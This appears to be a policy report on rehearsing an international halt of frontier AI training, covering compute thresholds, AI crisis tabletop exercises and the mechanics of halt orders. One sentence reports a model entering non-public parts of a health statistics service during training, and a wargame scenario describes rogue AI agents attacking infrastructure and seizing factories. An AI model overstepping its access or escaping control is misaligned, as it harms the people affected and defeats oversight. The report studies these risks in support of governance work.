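# Designing an international exercise programme for a coordinated halt of AI training

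## What is a coordinated halt of AI training, and why rehearse one?

A coordinated halt of AI training is a temporary stop, agreed between states, of the computations that produce the most powerful AI models. Researchers have drafted several plans for one. No government has adopted any of them, and nobody is known to have rehearsed a halt.

A halt might happen only once, at short notice, with no chance to learn on the job. Officials in rival states would have to act within hours or days, mostly through private companies, and each state would want proof that the others had acted too. They would depend on a halt mechanism, meaning the standing rules, official contact points, legal powers and technical means for ordering a halt, carrying it out and checking it. An exercise tests that mechanism and leaves open whether anyone should ever use it.

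### What a halt would stop, and what would keep running

A modern AI model is a file of billions of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. The model attempts a task, the software measures how far off the result was and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats, often for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Using the finished model to answer a question, called inference, doesn't change the weights and needs far less hardware. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

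That gap explains why proposals aim at training. Ten thousand chips need a large building with enough power and cooling to run them, and according to Barnett, the vast majority of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October op-ed in Mint by members of an interdisciplinary research group, concedes that one computer training a small model may be impossible to detect. But it argues that going well beyond the current frontier would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A halt therefore covers only runs above a set size.

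During a halt, people could still use chatbots and companies would still earn money from the models they already have, which makes a halt much cheaper than switching off the data centres. But a halt only stops a training run and does not undo it. Developers save many checkpoints during a run (copies from which training can resume), and the weights of the largest openly available models come to about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. Barnett calls the verified deletion of a model an unsolved problem. If the danger lies in a model that somebody has already finished, governments would have to control inference as well, possibly on clusters of a few chips, because stopping training would not contain it.

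### One draft, in its own figures

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with commentary. It is a useful reference case because it sets specific limits on training, measured in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations a run uses. The treaty would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP.

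These limits cover even models well behind the frontier. By the paper's estimates, two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would forbid anyone from training similar models again.

A second rule covers hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. This rule supports the first by making it slow to reach 10^24 FLOP outside monitored facilities. Based on the paper's rating of the chip, 16 H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach that limit, though they would pass 10^22, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about a week. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under three hours. Real runs are slower than the theoretical maximum, but a large data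 centre that starts a new run after a halt begins could still cross the limit the same day, which matters for anyone planning a drill.

Two bodies would govern the agreement. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would act by consensus, approve challenge inspections and appoint a Director-General to head the second body, the Coalition Technical Body. The technical body would track chips, check how their owners use them and propose changes to the technical rules. Either council member could veto its decisions.

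The draft is an imperfect fit for a short-notice halt. Scher and colleagues want a standing ban that could last decades and would include limits on research, whereas the halt discussed here is temporary. But Article III lets the Director-General change the FLOP thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change can last thirty days, after which the council must approve it. An emergency halt under this draft would probably be a sudden lowering of those thresholds. The research limits matter less for a short halt, since Barnett expects governments to need them only if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months.

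All of this is one group's proposal, which describes many of its numbers as guesses and states that the political will for it does not exist. One rival design, the "hardwired pause" in the Mint op-ed, would stop the production of chips that can train models but let factories make chips fit only for inference. A rehearsal of it would have to involve chip plants and their suppliers as much as data centres.

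### The calls of 2026, and the refusal

Most of the prominent calls of 2026 were for the ability to slow AI development, and few were for an actual halt. On 4 June Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, a report on the growing share of its AI development that it hands to AI systems. Scientific American quoted its central request, that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) presented the report as a stronger request, for the major laboratories to actually slow down or pause, and noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days before the report. According to Outlook Business, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, told his readers that Anthropic wanted people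 to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take".

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement comes closest of the year's appeals to requesting a halt mechanism, because it asks a government to help build tools.

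In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the essay is not a third request like the previous two. He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also set out principles for US legislation that include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves.

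US President Donald Trump has been firmer still. After the November midterm elections, NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reported that he and his party have opposed any slowing of AI. Trump's stated reason is competition with China: "Whoever wins AI, wins." The Democrats' victory in those elections may bring more regulation, but an American halt order would still have to come from the president. The best-known bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, was introduced in June and has not passed. It would pause the construction of new data centres but would not stop training runs in existing ones.

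In early December, on the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The next day, Lifland (2026) went further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group. He argued that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal, with the MIRI draft as one candidate. He reasoned that getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

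People do want the option of a coordinated halt, including some who run the companies concerned. Far fewer support using it, and the government that matters most is opposed.

The option to halt may also expire. Barnett groups the ways this could happen into four: chips spread too widely to track, better methods make the compute thresholds useless, someone trains a dangerous model, or politics turns against restraint. He cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold saving takes between about seven months and two years, and a threshold written into a treaty or an exercise script would become outdated just as quickly. He rates some of these changes, such as algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model, as almost impossible to reverse, and others, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections,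 as reversible. But he also says that nobody can currently locate a point of no return, so his case for urgency is an argument without a specific deadline. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft, so his paper should not count as independent support for it.

### The four steps a drill would test

Any halt follows a trigger, the event or finding that leads states to consider one. Once they decide to halt, four things have to happen.

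1. The order goes out. A halt order tells each participating state that the halt has begun, what it covers and by when. Somebody has to be awake to receive it and has to believe that it is genuine. The incident hotline that the United States and China agreed to set up in September might one day carry such a message, though its stated job is to report incidents.
2. Each government gives the order legal force. A foreign ministry that accepts a message has not thereby bound a private company, and an official who lacks the power to command one can only ask.
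3. Companies and compute providers (the owners or operators of the data centres) stop the runs. They have to identify which jobs count as training above the limit, save a checkpoint and shut those jobs down while inference continues.
4. States confirm that the others have stopped. Without some assurance on this point, a government that has complied has a growing reason to start again.

The steps depend on each other in ways that are hard to see in a written plan. Suppose one country needs two days to find a legal basis for its order and another needs two hours. For most of those two days, the faster country has stopped training while its rival's data centres still draw full power. It cannot tell whether the rival is cheating or still doing the legal work, so the halt may collapse even though every official did the job correctly.

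Emergency planners commonly sort exercises by how much of the real machinery they put to work. Four kinds matter for a halt.

| Exercise | What people do | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification test | Contact points send and answer a test message | Dead numbers, empty desks, slow replies, trouble proving who sent the message | Whether anyone would act on it |
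| Tabletop exercise | Officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis | Gaps in authority, conflicting readings of a text, moments where leaders hesitate | Whether the procedures work at real speed |
| Functional exercise | Staff carry out their real procedures in real time and stop no computers | Missing signatures, failed handovers, orders too vague for an engineer to follow | Whether a run would stop cleanly and resume intact |
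| Full-scale exercise | Operators pause real computers and inspectors visit real sites | Technical faults, true costs, what an inspector can actually see | How states behave when they have a strong motive to cheat |

Cost and political exposure rise quickly down the table. A notification test takes minutes of a duty officer's time, while a full-scale exercise idles expensive hardware and lets foreigners into buildings that companies and armies prefer to keep closed. Holding only a few tabletop exercises, though tempting, would leave the third step of a halt almost untested, because discussion cannot show whether a data centre can separate its training jobs from its inference jobs in the middle of the night.

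### Is rehearsal premature, or harmful?

One objection is that nobody can rehearse a coordinated halt because the mechanism for it does not exist. There are no halt inspectors to send and there is no agreed form for a halt order. Whoever writes the exercise has to invent these missing parts, so it may test little besides those inventions.

The usual reply is that a draft is enough for a tabletop exercise, and that faults in a treaty should be found before states sign it. An exercise could test many questions about the MIRI text. If the Director-General lowers the threshold overnight and one council member vetoes the change by morning, were companies bound in between? If a model is half trained on the day the agreement takes effect, does the developer finish it under the limit for new models or the limit for existing ones, which is ten times lower? Who notices when an unmonitored cluster of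 16 chips passes 10^22 FLOP after a week? A good lawyer could find some of these problems by reading the draft, but could not learn from it whether American and Chinese officials, under time pressure and with incomplete information, would reach the consensus that the council needs.

This reply works well for tabletop exercises but only partly for other kinds. Some parts of a halt mechanism already exist, and exercises could test them separately. Governments have duty officers and emergency laws. Companies have held back training for their own reasons, most recently when Anthropic delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks. But staff cannot carry out procedures that nobody has written, and findings about one draft would transfer poorly to a design built around chip factories. No halt exercise is on record, so the claim that exercises would improve a halt agreement also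 rests on analogy with other fields rather than direct evidence.

Other critics worry that rehearsal would make a halt too easy to order, since drills create trained staff, tested phone lines and officials with a professional interest in the subject. Anyone who thinks a halt would be a mistake has reason to object to them. Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a halt: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their scheme, such as central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, are open to authoritarian abuse.

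The standard answer is that preparing for a halt does not commit governments to one. Barnett's stated aim is to keep governments able to impose restrictions if they come to believe that the risks are unacceptable, and he argues that steering or slowing AI takes largely the same equipment as halting it. His five policy recommendations do not include exercises, so applying his argument to them is an inference. The answer should persuade people who oppose a halt today but can imagine evidence that would change their minds. Amodei seems to be one of them, since he writes that if his company ever stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop". It should not persuade someone who thinks a halt would be wrong whatever the evidence. Making a policy easier to carry out does make it more likely, and supporters of rehearsal ought to admit this.

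Opponents of a halt have a better argument when they call it infeasible. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei's worry about authoritarian states as an objection to an American pause that China does not join, and asks him to say whether he would want one that included everybody. The two camps largely agree that a lone pause would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States stopping alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the others would stop and whether anyone could tell. Exercises can produce evidence on both questions, though some of it may strengthen the case against a halt, for example if inspectors in a full-scale drill kept missing a breach that the organisers had staged.

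## What have AI crisis exercises tested so far?

AI crisis exercises have so far tested how officials talk through an emergency. Nearly all were tabletop exercises lasting a few hours. None of those described here rehearsed a halt of AI training, and there is no known public record of such a drill, though governments and companies don't publish everything they practise. The results are still relevant to a halt because players in several games wanted to shut machines down or contact China quickly, and found they had no ready way to do either.

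### Three European cabinets

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The organisers were RAND Europe (part of RAND, an American non-profit research organisation), the UK AI Security Institute, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

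In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the state had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the ministers could still put pressure on FlowGPT's developer because the state had funded it. They lost that leverage in the second turn, when a rival model appeared that was just as capable, had few safety limits and was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it.

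The officials had no agreed point at which a run of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Officials deciding whether to order a halt would face the same problem. For example, the emergency power in the MIRI draft depends on a judgement that delay would pose a security risk, and officials could lose a day arguing over whether an event qualifies.

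They also could not independently judge how dangerous the model was, and relied on what its developer chose to share. Participants thought public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to demand more information. In a halt, the same dependence would affect the third step, because a government that cannot see into a data centre has to rely on the company to say which jobs are training runs.

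Participants agreed that they needed international cooperation but found negotiation too slow once the crisis had begun. They asked for multilateral arrangements that governments could activate quickly. This is the finding that most directly supports a standing halt mechanism. But the participants all played ministers in a cabinet, so the finding rests on the judgement of experienced people, not on measured delays between real governments.

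### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND has run by far the largest series of these exercises. They deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a human can. The standard game has 10 to 16 players, takes two hours and needs no preparation. In most versions, the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a security crisis. An expert briefs them and a facilitator leads the discussion. The scenario then changes, usually for the worse. Notetakers record which issues the group got stuck on and which tools and plans it wished it had.

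*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario that is most informative about shutdowns. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators establish that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

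All four groups wanted to turn off machines that might be infected but doubted that the government could do it on a wide scale. They wanted a targeted shutdown of the riskiest systems. The government would need to know which systems were in use and be able to work at short notice with the companies that owned them, including foreign manufacturers. Some players thought the off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, in case the software was already compromised. Players mostly pictured companies as partners, and the report's list of seven capabilities and five plans they wanted does not include a legal power to compel a company.

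A training halt would be easier in some ways, because the largest training runs are less scattered than drones and cars. The players said they would isolate potentially compromised data centres no matter who had launched the attack. But training could continue inside a data centre that had been cut off from other networks, and nobody in the report asks how to stop a training run.

In every run, at least some participants argued for more AI development during the crisis. They expected that stopping AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted a plan for building and deploying these quickly while under attack. A halt order issued during such an emergency would therefore meet opposition within the government issuing it. Drafters could exempt defensive work, but then somebody would have to decide which training runs count as defensive.

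### What players wanted from China

The players' attitude to China depended almost entirely on who they thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war that called for a forceful response, possibly including moves to forestall Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that players considered these responses incompatible, because a government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking it for close technical help.

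After learning the true cause in the second turn, players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis, which the planned incident hotline may partly provide. But a real government might have to decide whether to propose a halt before it knew the cause, while it still suspected the country whose agreement it needed. In one run, players added that the rogue agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would also need a secure way to talk.

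Slow attribution is a recurring theme. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In them, China exploits American anger about AI through an influence campaign that escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign interference and sabotage apart in time to respond usefully. They also found that state and local officials might face these incidents first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The same communication gap would affect a halt order sent to a national capital if a state or city had to help enforce it.

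The scenario closest to the politics of a halt involves no attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

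Players who cared more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

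The same briefing led some participants towards a deal and others towards a race. This suggests that the decision to halt may depend on beliefs that players bring with them, which a better-drafted halt order would do little to change. Participants also wanted the government to be able to check Chinese and American technical claims about AI. They were thinking of claims of progress, but checking a rival's claim to have stopped would require some of the same knowledge.

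### The rest of the record

RAND reports hundreds of simulations on the web page for its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, but the published accounts cover fewer. RAND has synthesised 26 games about losing technical control and social stability, held between June 2025 and February 2026. They used five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, Remote Control and one on the geopolitics of energy on the Korean Peninsula. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17 games, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on a second set of 26. Adding these totals could count some games twice, because the Business and Civil Society scenario appears in both sets of 26.

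In the wider series' economic games, players worried that adopting AI fast enough to keep up with China would unsettle American society, but that the United States would fall behind if it slowed down. RAND reports that they found no easy answer. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Even with a pandemic under way, those players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models at all or to concentrate on the people trying to misuse them.

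Other games focus on rivalry between AI powers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, played over four years. It concludes that races to build AI are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that corporate and national interests are hard to align. The evidence is the facilitators' experience of running the games, so it reflects what stood out to people already close to the subject.

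RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how states might treat each other as AGI arrives. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, an exercise about when one country would use cyberattacks or military force to slow another's AI programme. Like a coordinated halt, such attacks would stop training runs, but without the target country's consent. A halt exercise could include the same question, since a government that suspected cheating during a halt might consider these measures.

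Companies have also taken part in exercises. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour tabletop exercise with more than 50 specialists from government and industry on responding together to a security incident involving AI. The exercise informed a guide on voluntarily sharing information about such incidents. The exercise is old by the standards of this field, and it covered cooperation between agencies and companies that wanted to help, whereas companies that receive a halt order might not want to cooperate.

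Top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, according to an October Axios report, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They mostly expected the event to be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, which it said "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

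According to Curi, the planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI after such an event, and they focus mainly on educating members of Congress. If Curi is right, companies are preparing to influence the decision about restrictions. It is not known whether any of them has also practised obeying a government order to stop training. Their engineers may well have paused training runs many times for technical reasons, but that would not test whether they could recognise a valid halt order or explain to an outsider what they had switched off.

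### The exercises set against the four steps

The table compares the exercises whose subjects are closest to a halt. In all of them, the players only talked, so the last column gives the step their discussion came closest to.

| Exercise | Participants | Length | Kind | Nearest step of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European cabinets, published 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries | Two turns | Tabletop | Sending the order: no agreed trigger, and negotiation too slow |
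| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | 50 people over four runs, mostly analysts | Two hours a run | Tabletop | Stopping: players wanted targeted shutdowns and had no means for them |
| Two Moonshots, published 2025 | Players advising a US president, six runs | Two hours a run | Tabletop | Confirming: players wanted to be able to check technical claims |
| Societal Warfare, 2025–26 | Former officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, seven games | Two hours a game | Tabletop | Giving legal force: unclear roles for federal and state officials |
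| CISA with industry, 2024 | More than 50 specialists from government and companies | Four hours | Tabletop | Sending the order: information passed between agencies and companies |
| OpenAI's own exercises | OpenAI teams | Undisclosed | Discussion | Unknown |

Confirmation has had the least attention. None of these players had to decide whether to believe a rival's claim that it had stopped.

### How much weight the findings can bear

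Discussion games are good at exposing missing authority and confused thresholds. When senior officials cannot say when an incident becomes a crisis, or who could switch off a dangerous system, the gap is probably real, because they are the people who ought to know. Some answers also recur across groups with different backgrounds, which makes them more credible. All four Robot Insurgency groups asked for targeted shutdowns and a channel to China, although one group consisted entirely of current or former government people and another had 11 analysts among its 12 players.

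Tabletop exercises are poor at measuring time. In Robot Insurgency, a week of the story passes between two briefings. The game skips what would happen in that week, such as lawyers drafting an order, a minister refusing to sign it, and a company asking for clarification. A player can say "isolate the data centre" and the group moves on. Tabletops can't show how long it takes to get an order signed, or whether a training run would stop when an engineer tried to stop it. Testing these requires functional and full-scale exercises.

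Some findings also follow from how the scenarios were written. Smith and colleagues withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, and their leading conclusion was that players badly needed to know who the attacker was. In the European scenario, a state-funded company had developed the dangerous model, and officials agonised over turning against a national champion. The conclusions may still be right, but the designers chose which problems the players would face. In most of these scenarios, the danger came from models already in use. A pause in training would not have removed FlowGPT or the rogue agents, so the fact that players didn't ask for one is weak evidence about whether officials would want a training halt. Two Moonshots is the main exception, because its threat was a system that China had yet to build.

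The European exercises reached between 45 and 60 officials in total. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former government people. RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or might be affected by it, and added people who had shown an interest or were recommended by its own AI policy experts. That is a sensible way to find informed players, but it probably leaves out officials who think the subject is overblown, some of whom would be present in a real crisis. The project's donors included Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both long-standing funders of work on AI risk. RAND states that the donors had no influence on its findings.

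The absence of Chinese players matters more than the number of players. RAND's economic games included some players from Asia, but the officials in Robot Insurgency all came from the American government, and every participant played an American. The officials asked for a back channel to Beijing, but nobody was playing the Chinese government. Their request is evidence that American officials would want to talk, but the exercise could not test whether Chinese officials would respond or believe what they heard.

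Rich Girven, a RAND researcher who worked on several of the games, calls the policy field they serve "still largely speculative" and presents the games as a way to bring structured feedback into it. That description of the games seems fair. Smith and colleagues propose running the same scenario again with some of the missing tools supplied, such as rapid attribution of an attack, to see whether they help, which could produce stronger evidence. A halt exercise could do the same by giving one group a draft halt mechanism and another group none. With a dozen players in each group the comparison would be rough, but it would begin to test whether having a mechanism changes what officials do.

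## Can a halt order reach every state quickly and be believed?

Nobody has built a channel for halt orders, but two existing arrangements come close. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear watchdog linked to the United Nations, keeps a worldwide network of emergency contact points, though the network is used to share news of radiation accidents, not to issue commands. The United States and China have agreed to open a channel for AI incidents but have published almost nothing about how it will work. Reaching every state mostly requires staff and telephone lines. Convincing states that a halt order is real is harder, because such orders would be rare, expensive to follow and identical in appearance to a forgery.

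### Who sends the order, and what it contains

Who sends the halt order depends on the agreement. Under the MIRI draft it would be the Director-General, which the present American government would be unlikely to accept. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A joint order from two or more governments looks more realistic for now. Each issuing government would send the same text to every participant, so a duty officer would expect matching copies from all of them, and a forger would have to imitate them all. A joint order would take longer to send because every issuing government must sign it first.

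A halt order also has to look different from the messages likely to precede it. Governments may first receive an alert that something has happened or a proposal to join a halt, neither of which obliges anyone to stop training. A tired duty officer should be able to tell from the first line which kind of message it is.

| Field | What the order states | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
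| Status | Real or exercise | Staff act on a drill, or ignore a real order |
| Serial number | The message's number and any earlier message it replaces | A desk mistakes a correction for a second order |
| Scope | The computing limit in figures and words, and whether work done before the halt counts | Companies stop different things |
| Start time | One date and hour in Coordinated Universal Time | Each capital assumes its own clock |
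| End time | When the halt lapses and who may extend it | A lost cancellation leaves the halt in force indefinitely |
| Authority | The issuing office and the clause it relies on | Nobody can tell an order from a request |
| Reply required | What to send back, to whom and by when | Silence could mean anything |

Small errors in a halt order could do a lot of damage. If someone copies the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations from a formatted document into a plain-text system, the exponent may lose its superscript, leaving "1024". Time zones could also cause trouble. Washington is 13 hours behind Beijing in winter, so if each starts the halt at noon local time, Washington will stop 13 hours later. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100s there could, at full theoretical speed, perform more than four times the limit.

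### Proving that the order is genuine

A digital signature lets a state check that somebody holding the sender's secret key approved the exact text of a halt order. The sender's software combines the text with the secret key to produce a short code, and the recipient's software checks that code with a public key that the sender handed over earlier. The check fails if even one character has changed on the way. A valid signature can't show whether the person who signed had the authority or had stolen the key, so an order should carry signatures from two separate offices.

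A state that receives a halt order should confirm it by ringing back, using a number from its own list and never one printed in the message. If rogue agents had compromised telecommunications, as players in one Robot Insurgency game feared, the call would have to use a line that shares as little equipment as possible with the route the message took. Embassies could also hold sealed code words, which are slow to distribute but need no network when used.

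### Who is awake to read it

Noon in Washington is one in the morning in Beijing in winter, and with more states on the list, some desk will always get the order at night. (Which states belong on it is a separate question.)

Under the IAEA's *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication*, each state names a warning point for nuclear accidents, which others can reach at any hour, and competent authorities, which have the expertise and standing to speak for the state. According to the IAEA, contact points are staff trained in emergency response and officially designated by national authorities. The agency shares their details only with member states and relevant international organisations, to keep the lines free for emergencies.

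When a state reports an accident, the agency's emergency centre in Vienna checks that the report is genuine and passes it to the other contact points. It mainly uses a secure website, with older means such as telephone and fax as fallbacks. States use standard forms, and the agency regularly tests whether the contact points answer.

A halt mechanism could copy most of this. Night-desk staff would need only enough training to check a signature and wake the right person, while a second official, always on call, would have the authority to reply on the government's behalf. But the nuclear network mostly carries warnings that the sender needs to give and the recipients want to receive. Recipients don't have to obey an order, so the network's record is weak evidence that a state would promptly acknowledge an unwelcome one.

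### Received, understood or silent

An automatic delivery receipt does not show that the official on call has seen a halt order, and an official who confirms receipt may still have misread it. Aviation guards against misunderstanding with the read-back, in which a pilot repeats the controller's instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. The official could likewise restate the halt order's scope, start and end in his or her own language, and the sender would compare that with the original. A correct read-back would show that the state had understood the order but not that it had accepted it, so the reply form should record understanding and acceptance separately.

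Some states may not answer at all, because a desk is unstaffed, a line is broken or the government has chosen not to respond. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A sender who hears only a ringing telephone can't tell which reason applies. The procedure therefore needs fixed steps, for example trying a second line after 15 minutes, the embassy after 45 and a call between ministers after 90. Those times are guesses that a drill would correct. At each step the sender would tell the other participants which states had not yet replied.

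Drafters also have to decide whether the halt should begin if some states have not replied. Requiring confirmation from every named state would let any of them block the halt by not responding. If the halt begins regardless, the states that respond promptly stop first and bear the risk that others keep training. A compromise would set the start several hours ahead and let the issuing governments cancel if an essential participant had still not replied, though a determined developer could use those hours to finish a training run.

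The chance of reaching every state in time also falls quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose each state has a 95 per cent chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others. The chance that all answer in time is about 90 per cent for two states but only about 60 per cent for ten. An equally reliable second line to each state would raise the figure for ten to about 98 per cent if the two lines failed independently, but a second line to the same desk would not help when the officer there is away.

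### The American and Chinese channel

In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and, in the White House's words, to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council's version uses the term "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments seem to mean the same thing, but because they use different terms, a halt order would need a text agreed in both languages long before anyone sent it.

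*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a speech on 10 November by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China. Bessent said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned against illusions about their differences. Nothing in the reported speech suggests that either government wants to use the channel to send orders or proposals for a halt.

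A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but Stan had already noted that the White House's summary did not define an incident. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during training and evaluation, and nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the United States would report such a case to China. Australia is not part of the channel, which links only those two countries. The EconoTimes report summarises an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who argued that without shared criteria one side could misread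 a technical event as an attack.

Trump and Xi settled little of this in public when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump, who had resisted regulation, then announced "joint guardrails" on AI. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported that when a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

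Bessent gave the most specific result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. None of these accounts reports that the channel has opened, that either side has named an office to run it or that anyone has sent a test message. The governments may have settled these matters privately.

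American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not survive the change of American administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to who staffed it. The new effort depends heavily on Bessent and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing mechanism with regular meetings and a narrow scope, informed by the two countries' long-running talks on military safety at sea. For a halt order, the safest arrangement would be a permanent duty office on each side whose contact number stays the same when ministers leave.

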